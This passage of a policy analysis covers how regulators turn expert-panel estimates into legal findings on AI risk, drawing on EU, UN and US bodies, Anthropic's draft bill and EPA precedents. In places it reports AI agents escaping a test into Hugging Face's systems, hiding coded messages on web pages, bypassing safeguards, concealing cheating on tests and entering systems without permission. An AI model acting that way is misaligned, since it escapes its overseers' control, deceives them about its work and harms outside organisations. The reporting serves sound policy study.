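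At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what its first work should cover. The topics under discussion were close to the Code's four risks and also included evaluation methods, but infrastructure was not a separate topic.

The Commission also draws on expertise from outside the panel. The Irish Times (2026) reports that it hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models might evade human control. According to Soares, the AI Office had 38 people on its safety team in July. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter which argues that the EU needs more capacity of its own, because the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

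A legal dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape from tests could limit both the requests and any alert. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If a court rejected that reading, the panel could have strong evidence about an unreleased model but no legal basis for an alert.

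### Panels that report without legal consequences

The United Nations has its own scientific panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The panel must produce a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study*. Secretary-General António Guterres told members at their first meeting that the panel's mandate was scientific, unlike that of an earlier UN body that had recommended policies (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

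The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, before a meeting of governments in Geneva. It warned that AI was advancing faster than either science or governments could follow. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. This is probably true, but a regulator can't do much with it, because it would be true whether the chance of a catastrophe were one in ten or one in a million, and it doesn't identify a model that an authority could investigate.

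The International AI Safety Report has a similar role. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. It reviews published evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a discussion of the findings in which one speaker used "systemic risk" much more broadly than EU law does, to include anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion.

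| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | General-purpose models and their risks in the EU | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI worldwide | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Legal route to company documents | Yes, through the AI Office | No | No |
| Who must respond | The AI Office, within two weeks of a complete alert | Nobody | Nobody |

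The UN panel and the Safety Report can discuss scenarios that are years away, and harms that no single company causes, such as the effect of AI on jobs. They can publish disagreements without settling them by a vote. But they depend on what companies choose to disclose, and governments can ignore them. The EU panel can start a process that ends with a company withdrawing a model. But it has to identify a particular model, get the support of at least 31 members and keep some of its evidence secret.

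Bengio sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the Safety Report, so the three bodies are not fully independent. A regulator that cites all three should check whether they reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

In September 2026 the UN panel's first thematic brief contained most of what Article 90 requires in an alert: a named company, the facts and the reasons for concern. The brief, described in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, examined the attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, bypassed safeguards and hidden attempts to cheat in their tests. Bengio said three conditions for losing control had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. If 31 members of the EU panel had endorsed a similar text and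 sent it to the AI Office as an alert, the Office would have had to decide whether to act.

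## The US federal government: security agencies, closed testing and the 2026 task force

The United States has no federal AI law, so no American expert panel can require a regulator to respond to its warnings, as the EU's panel can. The government has relied on executive orders and voluntary agreements, and a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders on the first day in office.

### The sector assessments of 2023

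That is how the government's broadest attempt to gather judgements about AI and infrastructure ended. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess how AI could endanger their sectors. The Treasury covered finance, for example, and the Department of Energy covered power. They had 90 days, and were supposed to repeat the exercise at least once a year. Nine agencies sent in assessments, and CISA sorted the risks into three categories:

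- attacks that use AI, such as a hacker using a model to find a way into a power company's network;
- attacks on AI systems, such as feeding false readings to software that predicts demand for electricity;
- failures in the design or use of AI, such as the same software misjudging demand in a heatwave, with no attacker involved.

The third category was a useful addition because accidents like the one in the heatwave are easy to leave out of a legal definition. SB 53 probably doesn't cover such accidents.

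The assessments were much less useful for setting a numerical threshold. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2024 that none of them measured risk by combining the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, and the auditors also blamed gaps in the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security. If an energy agency knows that AI could cause a blackout but hasn't estimated the probability or the cost, it can't tell Congress whether to expect a blackout above a $1 billion threshold once a decade or once a century.

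President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This ended the duty to update the assessments.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump's own order, signed on 2 June 2026, is narrower. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, to create classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. They had until 1 August to create the tests and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

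This is a capability threshold, and the order mentions no harm or risk threshold that it is based on. A small company's model could qualify if it were good enough at hacking, whatever it cost to train. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science assistant, the head of CISA and others. This decision seems to be the choice of threshold. The wording is less clear about who decides whether a given model has passed it, since developers are simply to "engage the Federal Government" on that question. Presumably the NSA will decide both.

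Developers take part voluntarily. If a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials help to choose these partners, which might include power companies. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

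Thirty days is a short time to gather expert judgement, because SaferAI's human panel could need up to a month of part-time work for a single type of cyberattack. The agencies would have to collect estimates for several levels of model ability in advance, then use the 30 days to find out which level the new model had reached.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also questions where the money will come from. The order set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it for 2027. The clearinghouse could help anyone estimating cyber risk, because the step-by-step models lack data on how quickly people find and fix flaws.

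Later in June, the government went beyond voluntary methods and forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company deciding whether to submit its next model for testing now has to consider that officials might use a high score as a reason to block the model.

### Whether the tests should be secret

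There are good reasons to keep tests like these secret. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain unrepaired flaws in real software, which publication would reveal to attackers. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless. Test designers can also use intelligence that outsiders lack. If they know that a foreign group is trying to break into a particular kind of control system, they can test whether a model would help, but publishing the task could reveal what they know.

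Because the testing is closed, outsiders cannot check whether the tests measure anything an attacker needs, or how reliable the results are. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model solves 28 of 50 tasks, or 56%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the model may well be above the threshold. If it had solved 2,800 of 5,000 tasks, the interval would be about 54.6% to 57.4%, entirely below the threshold. Someone who learns only that the model "did not meet the threshold" cannot tell these cases apart.

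The government could publish the number of tasks and the margin of error without revealing the tasks themselves. It could also let outside specialists with security clearances examine the tests and publish their general conclusions. The order requires neither, although respondents to the 2024 survey on thresholds supported outside verification more strongly than any other idea. The order also doesn't require the NSA's director to record why the threshold is where it is, so a successor could inherit it with no explanation of which attacks it was meant to prevent.

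An outside check would be especially useful here because of who runs the tests. CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the testers would be judging products their own departments want.

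Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that a government store of sensitive model details and threat data would attract attackers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The June order treats AI mainly as a tool for human attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports evidence that the agents left each other messages on disused web pages.

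In 2024 Koessler and colleagues could reasonably place escape from human control among the more speculative risks. By October 2026 federal officials were treating it as a current problem, and they made control of models one of the main subjects of a new risk report and told companies to report incidents promptly. The break-in was probably not the only reason, since other companies' models had also got into systems they were not meant to access.

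The change is justified for only part of the scenario. The break-in showed that agents can escape from a test and attack an outside organisation, so those steps now count as near-term. It provided little evidence about how often an escape would kill 50 people or cost $1 billion. The law firm Baker Botts noted in November that no disclosed incident had caused damage on that scale (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

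That record is only weakly reassuring. If each of ten comparable escapes had a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none would cause one (0.74<sup>10</sup>). So ten escapes without a catastrophe would, on their own, barely rule out a one-in-four chance per escape. A much lower chance would still matter, because at ten escapes a year, even one in 1,000 would mean a catastrophe every century on average. To decide between one in four and one in 1,000, officials need people who understand what an escaped agent could reach and what would stop it. Later agents will also be more capable than the ones in the record.

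### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

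The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027, though the charter allows an extension. The charter reportedly covers risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water. These sectors resemble the 2023 list, but the task force has one deadline for all of them, and its leaders are senior officials rather than engineers with technical knowledge of how, for example, a water system fails.

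For more specialised knowledge, the task force is commissioning a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, which falls under the federal law on advisory committees. The report will have three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability".

Elections are not among them. The White House's account of the meeting, which NDTV carried in a syndicated report, also mentions "other concerns", so the council could add elections. The government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, so an attack on voter rolls could fit under the first heading. A forged video of a candidate would be much harder to include.

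The council is not fully independent of the task force. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council and used to be Trump's AI adviser, is also one of the task force's outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The article also reports that officials expect industry to remain the main manager of AI risks, and quotes Clayton saying the risk of not being first is high. He may be right, but comparing that risk with the risk of an accident would require estimates of both. The White House's account includes no probabilities or harm thresholds for the council to work with.

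The task force may do more for future estimates by collecting incident reports. Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require such warnings. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Good reporting would let a later panel at least count how often models escape, but if reporting is voluntary, the panel would have to guess how many cases went unreported.

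Kupor has said that the government will not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves. In an interview reported by MeriTalk, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards and officials could still check the results. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

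The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate prosecutions and act as its contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December Clayton's group met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. As of early December, neither the council's report nor the task force's appears to have come out.

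### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

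The numbers match those in SB 53. The California Legislature recorded no reason for choosing 50, so Congress could adopt a number that no one has justified in writing. The threshold of 50 would matter more in the federal bill because it would determine when the government can stop a model, whereas California uses it mainly to determine what companies must assess.

The procedure would work like this:

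1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examines the developer and its models. The developer can pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of the listed kinds, it must notify the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department decides whether to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and has to make its own case there.
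4. A judge decides. No other federal agency or official can suspend the model.

The 72 hours begin only when the assessment is complete, so an agent that has already escaped could do its damage before the deadline.

The word "imminent" causes a different problem for biological weapons. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that anyone can download, and experts think it would help amateurs make a pathogen. An attacker might need a year or more to use that help, so a judge could find that the danger isn't imminent at release. By the time an attack is imminent, thousands of people may have copies of the model, and a court order against the developer would achieve little. "Imminent" also doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, a gap it shares with SB 53.

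*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also override parts of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

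Hashim's other main objection concerns the court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model will cause a $5 billion cyberattack within a month, and suspending it for that month would cost $300 million. The expected damage is $500 million, so suspension is worthwhile, but a judge who concentrated on the $300 million might refuse. Calvin's point has some force, although the judge would have just decided whether the danger existed and so could hardly ignore it altogether.

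Anthropic told Reuters that the draft would let the government block dangerous uses of the most powerful models and would require testing, openness and independent evaluation. The draft grew out of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework the company published in June, which also warned that AI systems doing AI research could make the other dangers worse. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, told critics that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Cimino said the new version would make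 clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

Bullock was more favourable than most critics. In comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft pretty reasonable and said it had better rules on auditors' access to information, though he thought it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. He also suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit officials' powers, because a president could use an emergency shutdown to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after the Pentagon ban in February and the forced suspension in June. But a court could guard against such abuse without a ban on federal safety standards, so the argument supports the judge's role more than the rest of the draft.

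In early November the draft was still an early, private text, and one of several competing proposals.

### RAND's panel on 11 legal approaches

In January and February 2025, RAND asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy which kinds of law or policy might make an AI catastrophe less likely. Over three rounds of an online Delphi study, the panel judged how desirable and how feasible 11 categories of measures were. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the study.

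The panel was not very hopeful about any of the measures. It saw the most promise in rewards for finding and disclosing risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The panel thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on steps that don't need the federal government, and on smaller improvements such as legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

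By the end of the study, participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. Politics may explain part of this, since Trump rescinded Biden's AI order during the study. The Delphi method may also have contributed. Experts who read each other's comments learn about obstacles they had not thought of, and it is usually easier to name an obstacle to a law than a way around it. If the panel was reacting to a new president, its ratings could become outdated quickly, but practical obstacles such as a shortage of qualified auditors would remain under any government.

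A legislature should also be careful with the low ranking of mandatory audits. An expert might expect audits to work well but still rank them low, believing Congress would never require them. That helps a campaigner choose where to spend money, but it is a poor reason for Congress to reject audits, because Congress can make them feasible by voting for them.

The forecast about federal action has held up so far, since Congress had not passed an AI law by October 2026. But the panel answered about a year and a half before the break-in at Hugging Face, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would now require independent evaluation. RAND could ask the same 24 people again and add a separate question about how much each measure would reduce the risk if Congress passed it.

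## Writing the finding: what courts require and a worked example

A regulator that wants to act on an expert panel's estimates has to turn them into a finding, which is a written conclusion, with reasons, on which a legal step depends. A company can then challenge the finding in court. The most useful precedents come from older risks, such as air pollution and industrial chemicals.

### The 2006 elicitation on fine particles

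In a 2006 study for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 12 experts estimated how many deaths would be prevented by reducing fine particles, which are specks of soot, sulphates and other material no more than 2.5 micrometres across. Avoided deaths had made up 85% to 95% of the dollar value of the benefits in the agency's earlier analyses of air pollution rules, so an error in the estimate of deaths could distort the whole result. The National Research Council had advised the EPA in 2002 to use formal elicitation of expert judgement where data were limited or conflicting.

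Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) describes the study, which the consulting firm ran with officials from EPA and the White House budget office. To limit its own influence on the choice of experts, the firm counted publications and asked 32 of the most published authors to nominate experts, and 25 replied. The firm had divided the 32 into four groups and given each group different criteria for its nominations, such as knowledge of long-term exposure or of biological mechanisms.

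Most of the first nine experts were epidemiologists, so the firm recruited three more from a research institute's list of biologists, toxicologists and physicians. Eight of the final 12 had also been among the 32 potential nominators. Nobody could nominate themselves, but the panel still came from a fairly small group.

The experts received more than 150 papers, and most of the experts attended a workshop. Two interviewers then questioned each expert for about eight hours. They mainly asked by what percentage yearly adult deaths in the US would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. Before giving numbers, the experts had to discuss the evidence, including studies with conflicting results. They then gave their estimates as a range of percentiles, while software showed them the resulting curve and the number of deaths it implied.

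At a second workshop, the experts saw each other's answers labelled with code letters. They could revise their answers in private if they gave reasons. Four made revisions, but only one changed his percentiles.

The experts' median estimates ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%. Ten were at least 90% sure that fine particles cause early deaths, while the other two put the probability at 70% and 35%. Almost all gave wider ranges than the statistical margins of error in the studies they relied on, which is encouraging because experts usually make their ranges too narrow.

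Industrial Economics chose not to publish a combined estimate. It had picked the panel to cover the range of respected opinion, so an average would have weighted each view by how many panel members held it rather than by its support among scientists. The firm did find that removing any one expert changed a pooled result by no more than 8%.

### Why the estimates did not set the standard

EPA tightened its daily limit for fine particles to 35 micrograms and kept the annual limit at 15. In its cost-benefit analysis, EPA (2006) compared what meeting the new standards would achieve in 2020 with what meeting a stricter annual limit of 14 would achieve.

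| | Limits EPA chose | Stricter annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided a year, lowest expert | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Deaths avoided a year, highest expert | 13,000 | 24,000 |
| Yearly benefits | $9–76 billion | $17–140 billion |
| Yearly costs | $5.4 billion | $7.9 billion |

The benefits exceeded the costs even on the lowest of the experts' average estimates, although that expert's range went down to $0.8 billion. The stricter limit would have added more benefits than costs on every expert's average estimate. If EPA had set the standard by comparing costs and benefits, the elicitation would have supported the stricter limit, which EPA rejected.

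The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set air quality standards that protect health with "an adequate margin of safety", and courts have held that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them.

This explains why the dollar figures did not determine the standard, but the experts had also estimated deaths, which are a health matter. Timing partly explains why those estimates did not determine the standard either. The final report on the elicitation is dated 21 September 2006, the day EPA issued the standards, and the agency released the benefits analysis on 6 October, according to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Review of the Particulate Matter* (2006). A note at the front of the elicitation report also restricts its use to benefits analysis.

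The estimates would have been less help than they seem anyway. Eleven of the 12 experts saw too little support for a concentration below which fine particles are harmless. If no such level exists, each microgram removed prevents some deaths. Science then cannot show where the margin of safety becomes adequate, so someone has to decide how many of the remaining deaths to accept.

EPA's scientific advisers had recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14, but the agency set it at 15. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back to EPA because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 was enough to protect health.

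Federal auditors at GAO reported that EPA left the estimates out of the executive summary of its draft analysis because it considered them so uncertain. The final summary did include the experts' range. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) collects comments on the study from six outside reviewers, so readers can compare the method with its critics' views.

### EPA's later advice

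EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), which is not official policy, describes the agency's experience with expert elicitation. It defines elicitation narrowly, requiring an unambiguous question, a formal procedure, a shared body of evidence, and numerical answers, usually given to an independent interviewer.

The task force checked whether a question was clear enough by imagining putting it to a clairvoyant who knows everything. If a homeowner asks how much lead is in the soil at her home, the clairvoyant cannot answer until she explains how deep a layer of soil to include, whether paved areas count, and whether she means the soil as damp as it is today. Some of the AI questions in earlier sections would fail this test. For example, the Delphi study of 24 AI risks did not define its "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, so a clairvoyant could not tell whether a government's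 future policy fit it.

Like the IDEA protocol, the task force would keep value judgements out of elicitation. It would leave them to elected or appointed officials. It also repeated the American Bar Association's warning about a "false sense of precision" where the underlying science is very uncertain.

EPA had used elicitation since the late 1970s for pollutants including ozone and lead, but the task force reported that none of the early results became the basis of a regulatory decision. A closer precedent is EPA's criteria for certifying a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. They accept expert judgement when measuring a quantity would require an experiment that is impossible in practice. A regulator that restricted an AI model because of a panel's estimate would be in a similar position, since it cannot run the attack to see what happens.

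### Weighting experts by test questions

Industrial Economics considered giving more weight to the experts who were better at estimating. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for doing this at Delft University of Technology. Alongside the real questions, experts answer test questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

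The analyst scores calibration first. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. With 20 test questions, the ideal result is 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bands. The analyst calculates 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values in each band, *p* is the expected share, and Σ is the sum over the four bands. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst looks up in a standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.

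The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In this invented example, the second expert gives much narrower ranges, but the true values fall outside them more often.

| | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
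| Expert A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 |

Expert A gets 98% of the weight, although Expert B's ranges missed only four more of the 20 true values than Expert A's did. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score, and Expert B might fall below it and get no weight.

Researchers disagree about whether performance weights improve on equal weights. Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that supporters had tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which makes the method look better than it is. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed this problem using data from 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined score for calibration and information.

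However, the gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on calibration alone. This matters to a regulator comparing a risk with a legal limit, because a narrow range may leave out a real possibility that the risk is above the limit.

Industrial Economics decided against test questions because it doubted it could write ones equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists. A panel on power grids would have the same difficulty. Organisers could test grid engineers on how long past repairs took, but they have no record of AI-assisted blackouts to base questions on. They could therefore weight experts' answers on repair times by their test scores and weight all other answers equally. European regulators would at least find weighting by test scores familiar, since the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, lists it alongside Delphi in its *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in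 food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014).

### What American courts ask

The leading case on how much risk justifies regulation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene decision. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the agency assumed no level was safe. The Court threw out the new limit because the agency had not first found that the old one left workers at significant risk.

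Three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court said the agency had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". They added that this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty. For example, they said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. They were interpreting a workplace safety law, so a court could read an AI law differently.

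The section on cyberattacks describes a proposal that a regulator act when there is a 20% chance that the true rate of attacks exceeds a limit. Under a law like the one in the Benzene case, a 20% chance would not meet the test. The regulator could still be cautious by choosing a stricter limit and showing that the rate is more likely than not above it, as long as it could defend calling the risk at that limit significant.

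In the 1983 State Farm case, the Supreme Court overturned the road safety agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must explain how the evidence supports its choice and cannot simply point to uncertainty. Judges also consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. Legislatures face a looser standard. California's legislature could lower its threshold from 100 people to 50 without recording why, but a federal agency that did the same by regulation would probably lose in court.

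In Loper Bright (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide what a law means, though they still defer more to agencies on facts and on choices that the law leaves to them. A panel of experts can estimate what a blackout would cost, but a judge decides whether lost business counts as "damage", even if the panel is unanimous. These are federal rules, and state agencies such as California's answer mainly to state courts and state law.

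The way a federal agency organises its panel can also cause legal trouble. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency seeks advice from a group that it set up or controls and that includes outsiders. The group needs a charter and a fair balance of viewpoints, and it normally has to open its meetings and papers to the public. It can close meetings that deal with classified information or trade secrets. Courts have occasionally stopped agencies from using reports by committees that broke these rules.

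The Act generally does not cover people who give advice individually, so twelve separate interviews are easier to arrange than a Delphi panel that produces a joint recommendation. In 1999 an appeals court also held that the Act did not cover a review panel that a contractor had chosen and managed for EPA. Using a contractor saves time, but the agency should still seek a balanced panel, because a company can challenge a one-sided one whether or not the Act applies.

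Another law requires clearance before a federal agency collects information from more than nine people. Industrial Economics cites this as one reason it first planned a panel of nine. The firm also reached a reasonable compromise on openness by publishing the experts' names and all their answers, but not which expert gave which answer.

### What EU courts ask

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to give reasons for their legal acts. The reasons must be clear enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it.

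*Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, decided in 2002, shows what this means when the science is uncertain. Farmers were adding Pfizer's antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to speed up growth. The Council, which represents the member states, banned this use because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the product.

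The court upheld the EU ban. It held that institutions can act before a risk is proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may also depart from their scientists' advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The court held that the institutions, not the scientists, decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and EPA's task force took a similar view.

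A European regulator therefore has more freedom to act early. If a panel found a 30% chance that a risk was above the limit, a court might well uphold a measure under the reasoning in Pfizer but strike it down under the Benzene test.

The Pfizer judgment may be less useful to the EU's scientific panel on AI, which can send the AI Office a formal alert. If the Office closed an alert without a proper scientific explanation, someone with the right to sue could cite Pfizer against the Office, but panel members and worried citizens probably lack that right. A company facing a ban would have it, so in practice the duty to give reasons protects companies better than it protects the public.

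### A model finding

Suppose a law lets a regulator restrict an AI model that creates a "significant risk" of contributing materially to a single cyberattack with losses above $1 billion, including lost business. SB 53 would not work for this example, because people would direct the attack and much of the loss would be lost business.

The regulator uses the power grid estimates from the section on cyberattacks, in which a blackout that lasts at least nine days costs more than $1 billion. The panel, its range, its dissenters and Model M are also invented.

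| Part | Text of the finding | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many blackouts costing the region more than $1 billion would attackers with access to Model M cause in the year from 1 March 2027, if its developer added no safeguards? | Value choice |
| Panel | Twelve specialists answered: four in power grids, four in cyberattacks, two in national security and two in testing AI models. | Fact |
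| Interests | One grid specialist advises a firm that sells security equipment to power companies. Without her answers, the central estimate changes by less than 10%. | Fact |
| Scenario | Attackers get into a power company's office network, cross into its control systems, cause a blackout and damage equipment that takes at least nine days to replace. | Expert judgement |
| Test results | On a simulated network, Model M helped testers cross into the control systems. No other widely available model did. | Fact |
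| Estimate | The central estimate is 0.0162 such blackouts a year, or one in 62 years. Without AI help it is 0.002, or one in 500 years. | Expert judgement |
| Range | There is an 80% chance that the true rate is between 0.0035 and 0.075 a year, and an 84% chance that it is above 0.005. | Expert judgement |
| Dissent | Two grid specialists think attackers inside the control systems would have a 0.2% chance of causing a blackout, not 2%, because operators could switch to manual control. The central estimate would then be one in about 620 years. | Expert judgement |
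| Limit | A rate above 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years, is significant. EU law requires insurers to be able to survive a loss that rare, and residents can protect themselves less well than insurers can. | Value choice |
| Legal definition | The harm comes from one attack and exceeds $1 billion. Model M contributes materially because it makes such blackouts about eight times as frequent. | Reading of the law |
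| Effect of the order | If Model M refused to help with control systems and with damaging equipment, the central estimate would fall to 0.0036 a year. | Expert judgement |
| Order | The developer must block both kinds of help before release. The remaining risk is acceptable. | Value choice |
| What would change the finding | The central estimate would fall below the limit if attackers inside the control systems had less than about a 0.6% chance of causing a blackout. | Expert judgement |
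| Expiry | The finding expires on 1 September 2027 unless the regulator renews it with new estimates. | Value choice |

The question counts as a value choice because the regulator decided which region and period to ask about. The 84% comes from fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of the rate, with an assumed standard deviation of 1.2. The natural logarithm of 0.0162/0.005 is about 1.18, so the limit is 0.98 standard deviations below the centre. About 84% of a bell curve lies above that point.

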